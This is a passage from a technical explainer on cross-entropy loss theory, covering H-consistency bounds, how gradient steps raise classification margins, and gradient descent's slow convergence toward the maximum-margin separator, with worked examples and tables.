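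The proof for bounded inputs takes the best classifier and scales up its weights. In the scaled classifier's cross-entropy, the contribution from misclassified examples grows with the scale, while the contribution from correctly classified examples away from the boundary shrinks. Examples close to the boundary also contribute. A suitable scale keeps the total low. Gradient descent finds a classifier with a loss about as low, and dividing that loss by log 2 gives an upper bound on its error. Gaussian data rule out the worst of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, where almost all of the points were crowded against the boundary.

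### Bounds for a given class of models

The guarantees so far apply either to a model with no limits or to linear classifiers. H-consistency bounds cover models in between, where H is the hypothesis set, all the classifiers a model can represent. These bounds compare a classifier with the best one in H instead of with the Bayes classifier.

Mao and colleagues gave the first such bound for cross-entropy in their 2023 paper. It requires H to treat all classes alike and to be able to produce any real score at any single input, as linear classifiers and neural networks with unlimited weights usually can. For a classifier h in H, let E be the amount by which its expected 0-1 error exceeds the lowest in H, and let C be the same difference for cross-entropy. Then

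E + G_01 ≤ √(2(C + G_CE))

G_01 and G_CE are the minimisability gaps of the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy. A minimisability gap is the lowest expected loss that a single classifier from H can achieve over all inputs, minus the average expected loss if we could choose the best classifier from H separately for each input. The gap arises because a single classifier must use the same parameters for every input.

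If the points in the four-point example are the entire population, a single weight can't get the cross-entropy below 0.628. But if w could differ between inputs, a huge positive weight at x = 1 and a huge negative one at x = 10 would bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired, so G_CE is 0.628. By the same reasoning, G_01 is 1/4.

At the minimiser of the cross-entropy, C is zero. The bound becomes E + 0.25 ≤ √1.256, or 1.12, so E could be as high as 0.87. The actual value is 0.5, since the classifier makes three mistakes when it could have made only one. The bound is true but useless, because the best possible error rate is 0.25 and so E can't exceed 0.75 anyway.

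More training can reduce C but not the gaps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, describe the gap terms as an inherent constant that depends on the model class and the distribution. They also sharpen the bounds for data with few ambiguous inputs, including when there are more than two classes, but the gaps remain in the sharper bounds.

The gaps vanish if H contains every function, which recovers the square-root bound, or if some classifier in H achieves the lowest loss possible for any function. A large network may come close to that loss, and Mao and colleagues consider this case particularly relevant to complex neural networks. Whether a given network does so depends on how well it can represent the true class probabilities over the whole distribution, which cannot be determined from its training loss.

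#### Why the square root appears

With a piecewise-linear loss such as the two-class hinge, the excess error is at most the excess loss, which is a better rate than cross-entropy's. In *A Universal Growth Rate*, Mao and colleagues show that the square root in cross-entropy's rate comes from smoothness. Suppose the probability of +1 is (1 + t)/2 for some small positive t. With a smooth loss, the best output is at a distance proportional to t from zero. A smooth curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point, so moving from the best output back to zero raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to t². Choosing the wrong label raises the error by t, which is proportional to the square root of that increase in loss.

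They prove that this rate is exact for the common smooth losses, with two or more classes, so it can't explain why practitioners prefer cross-entropy to the others. The losses still differ in their constants and gaps, which the 2023 paper compares across a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The table gives the bound for each loss when the gaps are zero and t is the excess loss, along with the test accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

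| Loss | Bound on excess error | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential | √(2t) | 87.37% | 57.87% |
| Cross-entropy | √(2t) | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | √(2t√K) | 92.03% | 69.87% |
| Mean absolute error | Kt | 90.35% | 8.99% |

The sum-exponential loss sums e^(−(score difference)) over the rival classes, without cross-entropy's logarithm. Mean absolute error is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, and generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between that and cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues argue that cross-entropy strikes the best balance. In their analysis, an upper bound on the gap shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, but a factor that depends on K appears in the last two rows only.

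The accuracies fit that account but are weak evidence for it. The paper notes that mean absolute error is hard to optimise with deep networks, which could explain the collapse on CIFAR-100 without the bound. And with ten classes, Kt is smaller than √(2t) once t is below 0.02, so the bound doesn't clearly favour cross-entropy even in theory.

Zhong's (2025) dissertation, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, brings this work together and extends the bounds to models whose scores can't exceed a fixed size. It also covers linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer separately. It shows that no useful bound of this type exists for some combinations of loss and model class.

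A calibrated loss is not always the better choice for a limited model. Mao and colleagues cite Long and Servedio, who found cases where minimising a calibrated loss leaves a constant error while minimising an uncalibrated one brings the error towards zero.

### From expected loss to training loss

These excess-loss bounds all concern the expected loss over the distribution, but training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. In the 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues connect the two with a bound for the classifier in H that has the lowest training cross-entropy. The bound replaces C with the sum of two terms. One measures how well the model class can fit random noise, and the other depends on the sample size and the largest loss any example can have.

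For modern networks the result is very loose. With losses of at most 10, a training set of 50,000 examples and a confidence level of 95%, the sample-size term alone is 0.12. After the square root is taken, the result allows 49 percentage points of excess error even with no gaps. The noise-fitting term makes the result looser still for a network such as the small Inception model, which fitted 50,000 random labels perfectly.

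The theory also doesn't distinguish between classifiers that make no errors on the training data. Any such linear classifier nearly minimises the training loss once its weights are large enough, wherever its boundary lies. Two of these classifiers may have very different expected losses on new data, but gradient descent can't use those losses. The classifier it approaches depends on how the gradient changes the margins during training.

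## How the gradient of cross-entropy raises the margin

### The gradient with respect to the scores

The cross-entropy loss on an example with correct class y is log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)) − z_y. The slope of the first term with respect to z_j is e^(z_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_j. The second term adds −1 if j is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened.

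At scores of (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the gradient is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Gradient descent subtracts it, so a step of size s on the scores raises the first by 0.335s and lowers the second by 0.245s, which increases the margin by 0.58s. If the second class is correct instead, the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), and the margin starts at −1 and increases by 1.42s.

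A gradient step of size s on one example's scores widens the gap between the correct class y and each rival j by s(1 − p_y + p_j), where p_y and p_j are their softmax probabilities. This amount is positive for every rival, and the margin is the smallest of the gaps, so the step raises that example's margin whatever the value of s.

A gradient descent step raises the correct class's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, the error probability. The entries of the gradient add up to zero, so the rivals' scores fall by the same total, divided in proportion to their probabilities. The stronger rival accounts for 73% of the fall when the scores are (2, 1, 0) and 99.3% when they are (10, 5, 0). As the scores grow, the fall becomes concentrated on the strongest rival, which determines the margin.

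### Comparison with hinge and squared loss

With two classes, the error probability is 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the steepness of the logistic loss at margin m. As m grows, it shrinks roughly like e^(−m) but never reaches zero. Beyond a margin of 1, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is flat, and the squared loss, (1 − m)², rises. The table gives the downward slope of each loss, which is the strength of the push towards a larger margin.

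| Margin | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | −8 |

The earlier single example, whose margin is the parameter w, again starts at w = 0, this time with a learning rate of 0.1. Under hinge loss, w reaches 1 in ten steps and stops. Under squared loss, the gap between w and 1 shrinks by 20% at each step, so w never passes 1. Under logistic loss, w passes 1 after about 27 steps and reaches 6.9 after 10,000 steps and 9.2 after 100,000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to w.

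If w = 3, hinge loss would leave the weight unchanged, squared loss would pull it back towards 1, and logistic loss would push it higher. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that larger scores can overshoot their targets under squared error but not under cross-entropy.

In practice the push does reach zero, because computers round. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard software computes the correct class's slope as p_y − 1, which becomes exactly zero when p_y rounds to 1. With two classes this happens at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The rivals' slopes do not round to zero at that point, so the gradient becomes lopsided, and optimisers that rescale it can take a sudden, very large step. In one task, where small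 networks learned to compute a² + b² modulo 97, a single such step cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while a corrected formula let it climb to 85%. Barron and colleagues add that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### How closely the loss follows the margin

With more than two classes, the margin still fixes the loss to within a narrow range. In the form log(1 + the sum over rivals j of e^(z_j − z_y)), the highest-scoring rival contributes e^(−m) to the sum, and each of the other K − 2 contributes something between zero and e^(−m). Therefore

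log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m))

The lower bound is exact for two classes, and the upper bound is exact when all the rivals tie, as at (2, 1, 1), where the loss is 0.551.

Lyu and Li express the same relationship using a soft margin, q, which is the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rivals' scores. The loss is exactly log(1 + e^(−q)), and q is never above the margin m and never more than log(K − 1) below it. With ten classes, log(K − 1) is 2.2, so a loss of 0.01 means a margin between 4.6 and 6.8. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 10.8, so the same loss allows any margin from 4.6 to 15.4.

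Within that range, the loss can fall while the margin shrinks. If the scores change from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1.1, −2), the loss drops from 0.551 to 0.354 because the third class now adds almost nothing to it, but the margin narrows from 1 to 0.9. A gradient step on parameters that many scores share can cause this, but a step on the scores themselves cannot, because it widens the gap between the correct class's score and every other score.

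### Which examples count most

The gradient of the training loss is an average over all the examples, with each weighted by its error probability. With two classes, an example with a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.269, about 40 times the weight of 0.0067 for an example with a margin of 5. A badly misclassified example has a weight close to 1. Hinge loss, by contrast, gives equal weight to every example with a margin below 1 and none to the rest.

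This weighting makes the total loss behave like a soft minimum over the margins. When the margins are large, the loss on each example is close to e^(−m), so the total is close to S, the sum of e^(−m_i). The largest term in S comes from the smallest margin, and there are only N terms, so

smallest margin − log N ≤ −log S ≤ smallest margin

Let S be the sum of e^(−margin) over the examples. For margins of 1, 3 and 5, −log S is 0.86, and the example with the smallest margin supplies 87% of S. Tripling the margins to 3, 9 and 15 raises −log S to 2.998 and that example's share to 99.8%. When one example dominates S this way, lowering the loss amounts to raising the smallest margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues use this effect in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) to find the direction in which a linear classifier's weights eventually grow.

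The approximation is poor when the margins are modest and there are many examples. Forty examples at a margin of 5 have about the same total weight in the gradient as one at a margin of 1. With 50,000 examples, log N is 10.8, and the total loss is only a rough guide to the smallest margin until the margins are much larger than 10.8.

### Shared parameters

Training changes parameters rather than scores, and a change in the parameters affects many examples at once. Let r_i be the weight of example i, 1/(1 + e^(m_i)), and let ∇m_i be the gradient of its margin with respect to the parameters. With two classes, a gradient descent step adds (η/N) times the sum of r_i ∇m_i to the parameters. To first order, the margin of example k therefore changes by

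(η/N) × the sum over i of r_i (∇m_i · ∇m_k)

In *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, Korbit and Zanon (2026) write the gradient for more than two classes in the same form, with the soft margin q in place of m and the error probability as the weight.

Apart from the signs of the labels, the inner products are the entries of a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which Zhao describes as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the corresponding formula for how an SGD step on one example changes the prediction for another, and notes that the kernel can change during training.

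The term with i = k is the squared length of ∇m_k, so an example's own contribution never lowers its margin. The other terms can be negative. For the two training points from the coordinate-search example, (−3, 1) labelled +1 and (−1, 3) labelled −1, a linear classifier with weights (−2, −1) and no constant gives margins of 5 and 1. The gradient of each margin is the input times its label, so the gradients are (−3, 1) and (1, −3), and their inner product is −6.

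With a learning rate of 0.1, the second margin rises from 1 to 1.132 and the first falls from 5 to 4.923. The first margin falls because its example has too little weight to offset the second example's effect on that margin. The average loss drops from 0.160 to 0.143.

The smallest margin can also fall. Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of the first point and one of the second, with the same weights. Together the copies now pull two and a half times as hard as the single point, and the next step lowers the single point's margin slightly below 1. But the copies' pull shrinks exponentially as their margin grows, and once their margin passes about 5.4, the smallest margin starts to rise.

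A small enough step guarantees a lower loss. The sum of the margin changes, each multiplied by its weight r_k, equals ηN times the squared length of the loss gradient. Unless the gradient is zero, the weighted average of the changes is therefore positive, although individual margins can rise or fall. The examples with the smallest margins have the most weight in this average.

#### Evidence from trained networks

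In real networks, many individual margins fall during training, often far enough to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, checked each training image whenever SGD used it and counted how often the network's prediction went from right to wrong. On CIFAR-10, only 31.3% of the training images were learned and then never forgotten in any of five runs. On MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% were. Checking images only when they came up in a batch undercounts the reversals. But the CIFAR-10 training masked random parts of the images, so some reversals may have occurred because the mask made an image harder to classify, rather than because the network changed.

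This can also happen without SGD's random batches. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient at every step and found small groups of images whose losses moved in opposite directions. For example, sky is common in pictures of planes but also appears behind other objects. One step makes the network more confident that sky means a plane, which lowers the loss on planes and raises it by a similar amount on other images with sky. The next step does the reverse. These swings come from steps that are large relative to the curvature of the loss, so the first-order formula alone doesn't explain them, though the gradients oppose each other as in the two-point example.

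Language models show the effect on a larger scale. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. They measured how much the changes in loss cancel out across tokens, where 0 means that every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 means that decreases and increases balance exactly. During an abrupt slowdown early in training, this measure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, decreases make up only 52.5% of the total change.

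A token's soft margin falls exactly when its loss rises, so nearly half of the movement was toward smaller soft margins. But the next token in a text is often uncertain, and these models were far from predicting every training token correctly, so the result doesn't show how margins behave after the training error reaches zero.

### Larger weights or a different direction

In a linear classifier without a constant term, scaling up the weights raises the margins of correct predictions but doesn't change any prediction. Changing the direction of the weights moves the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. The table shows four settings of the weights for the two-point example.

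| Weights | Smallest margin | Length of weights | Margin divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 1 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| (−4, −2) | 2 | 4.472 | 0.447 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| (−2, −2) | 4 | 2.828 | 1.414 |

The second and third rows have the same smallest margin, but the third row's boundary is more than three times as far from the nearest point as the boundary the first two rows share.

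A gradient step usually changes both the length and the direction of the weights. The step from (−2, −1) described above raises the smallest margin by 13% but lengthens the weights by only 0.3%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the change in direction. At (−1, −1) the two points contribute equally to the gradient, and a step only lengthens the weights.

The parameters of a deep network can grow in the same way if the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^D for some fixed D. A network of D layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, is homogeneous if it has no added constants (biases). Scaling up the parameters changes each margin m_i at a rate proportional to D × m_i. If every margin is positive, scaling up lowers the loss, so every gradient step increases the norm of the parameters.

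Prieto and colleagues measured how much of the training goes into lengthening the weights. They trained small networks and a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 and compared each update with the current direction of the weights. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the cosine of the angle between the two rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers. An update with a cosine of 0.9 still has a component perpendicular to the weights that is 0.44 times the update's length, so the weights keep changing direction. As the weights get longer, though, a perpendicular step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle.

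Prieto and colleagues also built an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient along the weights. A transformer trained with it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations on a subtraction task where ordinary training without a penalty on large weights typically shows no improvement on test data. The weights evidently did not need to grow for good test accuracy on these tasks. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding the rounding errors that very large scores cause.

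### Normalised margin and distance to the boundary

The normalised margin cancels the effect of larger weights, which leaves only the effect of their direction:

normalised margin = (smallest m_i) / ‖θ‖^D

‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. For a linear classifier without a constant, D is 1, which gives the last column of the table. In a homogeneous network with three layers, doubling the parameters multiplies both the margins and ‖θ‖³ by 8, so the ratio stays the same.

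The normalised margin can fall while the loss is falling. This happens at first in the example with 100 copies, where the smallest margin shrinks and the weight vector gets longer. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which replaces the smallest margin with a soft minimum, never decreases along gradient flow once the loss is low enough.

For multi-layer networks, they also use a version of the normalised margin that divides by the product of the layers' lengths. Suppose a two-layer network has layers of length 1 each. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged but raises ‖θ‖² from 2 to 100.01. The margin divided by ‖θ‖² therefore falls to about a fiftieth of its value, while the version based on the product doesn't change. Comparisons of normalised margins only make sense when they use the same definition.

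Neither version is always the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For two classes and a linear classifier without a constant, the distance equals the margin divided by the length of the weights. Adding a constant b breaks this equality, because b counts towards ‖θ‖ but doesn't affect how steeply the output changes with the input. For example, if the classifier's output is x − 3, a point at x = 4 has a margin of 1 and is at distance 1 from the boundary. But the parameters (1, −3) have length 3.16, so the normalised margin is 0.316. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent with the constant treated as an extra weight therefore doesn't lead to the standard support vector machine, which leaves b out of the length it minimises.

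In a deep network, an example's distance from the boundary also depends on how steeply the score differences change between the input and the boundary. If the margin can change by at most β for each unit of distance, an example with margin m is at least m/β from the boundary. Lyu and Li apply this to the network with its parameters scaled to length 1, so the normalised margin divided by β is a lower limit on the distance for every training example. A rise in the normalised margin raises that limit only if β doesn't rise as fast. *Probability-Dependent Gradient Decay in Large Margin Softmax* (2022) says that a loss that enlarges margins in the scores doesn't necessarily maximise them in input space, because a network distorts distances between its inputs and its outputs. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin and the distance to the boundary grew at different rates, and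 they suggest this may be because β was also changing during training.

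## Linear classifiers and the maximum-margin separator

For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the error-free classifier with the largest normalised margin. Theorists have reached this result by two separate arguments. The older one adds a penalty on large weights and shrinks the penalty to zero, and the newer one uses no penalty.

### The maximum-margin problem

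We consider a two-class linear classifier without a constant term. To keep the formulas short, we multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that the margin of example i is w·x_i.

Scaling w doesn't change the normalised margin, which is now the smallest w·x_i divided by ‖w‖. So instead of maximising it directly we can hold the smallest margin at 1 and make ‖w‖ as small as possible. This is the maximum-margin problem:

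minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i

The solution, ŵ, is called the hard-margin support vector machine ("hard" because every example must satisfy its constraint). The largest normalised margin of any w is 1/‖ŵ‖.

The KKT conditions give a way to recognise ŵ. A vector that meets all the constraints is the solution exactly when there are numbers α_i such that

ŵ = the sum over i of α_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 whenever ŵ·x_i > 1

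The examples with ŵ·x_i = 1 are the support vectors, and ŵ is a linear combination of only these examples. Deleting any other example leaves the solution unchanged. Because the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal, which need not hold for other optimisation problems.

Suppose there are two examples, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the labels already multiplied in. The constraints are w_1 ≥ 1 and 2w_2 ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, 0.5) and the largest normalised margin is 1/1.118 = 0.894. Both examples are support vectors, with α equal to 1 and 0.25. A third example at (1, 2) would have a margin of 2 and an α of zero, so it wouldn't affect ŵ.

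### Vanishing weight decay

Practitioners often add a penalty λ‖w‖², called weight decay, to the loss. The penalised loss has a minimum at finite weights even when the data are separable. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2003), proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the minimiser tends to that of the maximum-margin separator ŵ.

As λ falls towards zero, the penalty on long weight vectors shrinks and the minimiser grows without limit, so its direction matters more and more. Suppose there are 100 examples and two candidate weight vectors of length s, one with a normalised margin of 0.2 and the other with 0.1. With the exponential loss, e^(−m), the total loss is at most 100e^(−0.2s) for the first and at least e^(−0.1s) for the second. Once s passes about 46, the first is certain to have the lower loss, and the penalty is the same for both. The same happens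 when the two margins are closer, but at a larger s.

The argument works for any decreasing loss ℓ such that, for every ε above zero, ℓ(s(1 − ε))/ℓ(s) goes to infinity as s grows. For exponential loss the ratio is e^(εs), and logistic loss behaves similarly at large margins. For ℓ(m) = 1/m the ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε), so the proof fails. Hinge loss satisfies a version of the condition at a margin of 1, where it reaches zero, so hinge and logistic loss lead to the same separator as weight decay vanishes. The result also covers softmax cross-entropy with K classes, where the quantity to maximise is the smallest gap between an example's score for its correct class and its score for any other class.

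In the two-point example with the exponential loss, the minimiser's normalised margin is 0.824 at λ = 0.01. Cutting λ to a millionth raises it only to 0.873.

The penalty also determines which margin grows. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) studied solutions under a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. As they relaxed the limit, the solutions, which boosting approximately follows, tended to a separator that maximises the margin relative to that sum. This separator generally differs from ŵ.

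### Gradient descent without weight decay

Soudry and colleagues dropped the penalty. They proved that, on separable data, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates and w(t) converges in direction to ŵ. This holds from any starting point, for logistic loss and any other smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail. The loss has no explicit term for ‖w‖ or the smallest margin.

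The two-point example has an exact solution. With the exponential loss, summed over the two examples, gradient flow obeys

dw_1/dt = e^(−w_1) and dw_2/dt = 2e^(−2w_2)

Starting from zero, the solution is

w(t) = (log(1 + t), ½ log(1 + 4t))

| Time t | Weights | Training loss | Angle from ŵ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.40, 1.86) | 0.115 | 11.2° | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | (6.91, 4.15) | 0.00125 | 4.4° | 0.857 |
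| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 7.60) | 0.00000125 | 2.3° | 0.876 |
| Limit | Infinite | 0 | 0° | 0.894 |

Subtracting ŵ log t from the exact solution leaves a remainder ρ that tends to (0, log 2). Soudry and colleagues give a formula for this limit when the support vectors span the data. The step size times e^(−ρ·x_i), evaluated at the limit, equals α_i for each support vector x_i. The step size drops out in gradient flow, so in the example these factors are 1 and 0.25, which are the two values of α. The remainder therefore gives each support vector the share of the gradient that the KKT conditions require.

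Changing the starting point changes the remainder but not the limit. Starting from (0, 5), the normalised margin is 0.805 at t = 1,000, compared with 0.857 from the other start, but by t = 1,000,000 it is 0.876 from both.

#### The idea of the proof

The argument is easiest to follow for the exponential loss.

1. The weights grow without limit. The negative gradient is the sum of the x_i, each multiplied by a positive weight e^(−w·x_i). Its inner product with any separating vector is therefore positive, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if every margin goes to infinity.

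2. The support vectors take over the gradient. Suppose w(t) settles into a direction v, scaled so that its smallest margin is 1, and write w(t) as roughly g(t)v. An example with margin c in direction v then has a weight of about e^(−c·g(t)). If c = 2, its weight is only e^(−g(t)) times that of an example with c = 1, and this ratio goes to zero.

3. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions. Every step adds positive multiples of the examples to w, and in the long run almost all of what it adds comes from the examples with the smallest margin. The starting weights become negligible as w grows. So v is a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients, and since the KKT conditions are sufficient here, v = ŵ.

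4. The growth is logarithmic. The support vectors have margins near g(t) and weights near e^(−g(t)), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). The solution of that equation is log t plus a constant.

Step 2 assumes that w(t) has a limiting direction, which the full proof has to establish. Soudry and colleagues write w(t) as ŵ log t plus a remainder and substitute this into the update rule. In one step, ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the largest part of the gradient. The remaining terms change the remainder by at most a constant times t^(−ν), with ν above 1, so these changes have a finite sum.

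The exceptions are datasets in which a support vector has α = 0. For instance, with examples at (1, 0) and (1, 1), ŵ = (1, 0). The second example lies on the margin but contributes nothing to ŵ. Under gradient flow, w_1 grows like log t and w_2 like log log t, so the remainder is unbounded. The direction still tends to (1, 0), because log log t divided by log t goes to zero. Such datasets occur with probability zero when the data are drawn from a continuous distribution.

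#### More than two classes

Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all separable datasets and a small enough step, gradient descent on softmax cross-entropy gives each class k the weights w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k solve

minimise ‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖² subject to w_y·x − w_k·x ≥ 1 for every example x, with correct class y, and every rival k

The constraints require a margin of at least 1 on every example, so this is the maximum-margin problem for K classes. The proof is similar to the two-class one, because at large margins the loss on an example is close to the sum of e^(−gap) over its rival classes. Each example now has K − 1 constraints, and only its closest rivals can affect the limit. The problem reduces to the two-class one when K = 2, where only the difference w_1 − w_2 affects predictions and the best choice is w_1 = −w_2.

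#### Why the two arguments agree

Gradient descent and vanishing weight decay reach the same direction, and this doesn't depend on the loss having an exponential tail. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) compares the gradient descent path with the regularisation path, the lowest-loss weights of each length. It shows that for a linear classifier and any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, if either path converges to a direction on separable data, the other converges to the same direction.

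A small step of gradient descent on a convex loss never increases the distance to a point whose loss is lower than the loss after the step. The lowest-loss weights of length B are such a point while w(t) is shorter than B. If w(t) grew in a different direction from the regularisation path, it would eventually move away from one of these points, which is a contradiction.

### The 1/log t rate

The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the normalised margin and its largest possible value shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues show that both rates are tight. The distance between the directions of w(t) and ŵ also shrinks like 1/log t, with an extra factor of log log t for the exceptional datasets.

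The margin converges slowly because ŵ log t outgrows the bounded remainder only logarithmically. In the two-point example, the margin's gap from its limit is about 0.25/log t. The gap shrinks to 0.01 when t is about 8 × 10^10, where the training loss is about 10^−11, and to 0.001 when t is about 10^108. No training run will take that many steps, so "gradient descent finds the maximum-margin separator" is a statement about a limit.

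Larger steps can compensate for the vanishing gradient. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) divide the gradient by the loss and use a step size of 1/√(t + 1). For the exponential loss, they prove that the margin then falls short of the maximum by at most order log t/√t. Dividing by the loss changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. In the two-point example, the rescaled flow takes 311 units of time to reach the point that ordinary flow reaches at t = 10^108.

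Nacson and colleagues also tried the method on a 28-layer image network, using the full gradient of the CIFAR-10 training loss at each step. Dividing the gradient by its length cut the test error from 9.90% to 6.93%, though standard SGD with momentum and weight decay reached 4.45%. The drop to 6.93% may not be due to a larger margin, since faster progress on the training loss could also explain it.

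#### Early training

The slow rate applies to the end of the approach, and most of the turning can happen much earlier. In the two-point example, the weights initially move in the direction (1, 2), which is 37° from ŵ. By t = 10 the angle has fallen to 11°, but it reaches zero only in the limit as t → ∞.

A classifier may also not need the full margin on every example. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a result by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a good margin on enough of the training examples to give a guarantee on the test error, and does so much sooner than the 1/log t rate suggests. A few examples may still be close to the boundary at that point.

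*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) analyses how w(t) turns towards ŵ early in training. It measures misalignment by V, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w(t) and ŵ. If w starts more than 90° away from ŵ, it first moves to within 90°. After that, V falls at least as fast as a constant times log log t, until it reaches a floor that depends on the data. The proof follows the rate of change of V itself, so it applies from the start of training and not just in the limit. It covers exponential and logistic loss, with small steps.

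However, the theorem guarantees only weak alignment. If every input has length at most 1 and the largest normalised margin is γ, the guaranteed cosine is about γ, or about √γ on favourable data. With γ = 0.1, even the favourable case gives a cosine of only 0.32, an angle of 72°. Bao's simulations show much closer alignment early in training, and the paper leaves explaining the difference as an open problem.

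The guaranteed time is also very long unless γ is large. For γ = 0.1, the formula in the proof allows more than 10^(10^86) units of time for V to fall by 0.1. Bao proves a lower bound with the same log log t form, but its constants are far from those in the upper bound. The theorem describes the shape of the early dynamics but doesn't yet explain why alignment is so quick in practice.

### Why validation loss can rise while validation error falls

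Practitioners often monitor cross-entropy on a validation set, held back from training, and stop training when it begins to rise. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that validation cross-entropy will eventually rise if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example. That example's margin is negative and grows in size like log t. Logistic loss is nearly linear for large negative margins, so the example's loss also grows like log t. Meanwhile, the direction of w(t) keeps improving its margin on the training set, which may correct other mistakes.

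Suppose the two-point classifier has two validation examples, at (0.7, −1) and (−1, 1) with the labels multiplied in.

| Time t | Validation error | Logistic loss on (0.7, −1) | Logistic loss on (−1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/2 | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 0.407 | 2.823 | 1.615 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 0.119 | 6.217 | 3.168 |

The error halves between t = 10 and t = 1,000, but the average loss nearly doubles. The loss on the corrected example can fall by at most 0.786, while the loss on the other one has no upper limit.

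Soudry and colleagues also saw this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and they recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. That is sound advice if only the predicted class matters. For anyone who uses the probabilities, the rising loss means that the predictions are getting worse. At t = 1,000,000, the classifier assigns a probability of 99.8% to the wrong label for the second example.

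### Other loss functions

Gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction only if the loss falls fast enough at large margins. It generally fails to do so when the loss has a polynomial tail, such as 1/m for margin m. Nacson and colleagues explain that examples other than the support vectors then keep a non-negligible share of the gradient. If one example's margin stays twice another's as both grow, the ratio of its weight to the other's goes to zero under the exponential loss but tends to a fixed positive number under a polynomial one.

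The two-point example has an exact solution for the loss 1/(1 + m) as well. Gradient flow from zero gives

w(t) = ((1 + 3t)^(1/3) − 1, ½((1 + 12t)^(1/3) − 1))

The weights grow much faster than under the exponential loss, but their direction tends to (1, 0.794) instead of (1, 0.5). The normalised margin tends to 0.783, and further training does not raise it to 0.894. The direction of the lowest-loss weights of a given length also tends to (1, 0.794) as that length grows, as the theorem of Ji and colleagues implies.

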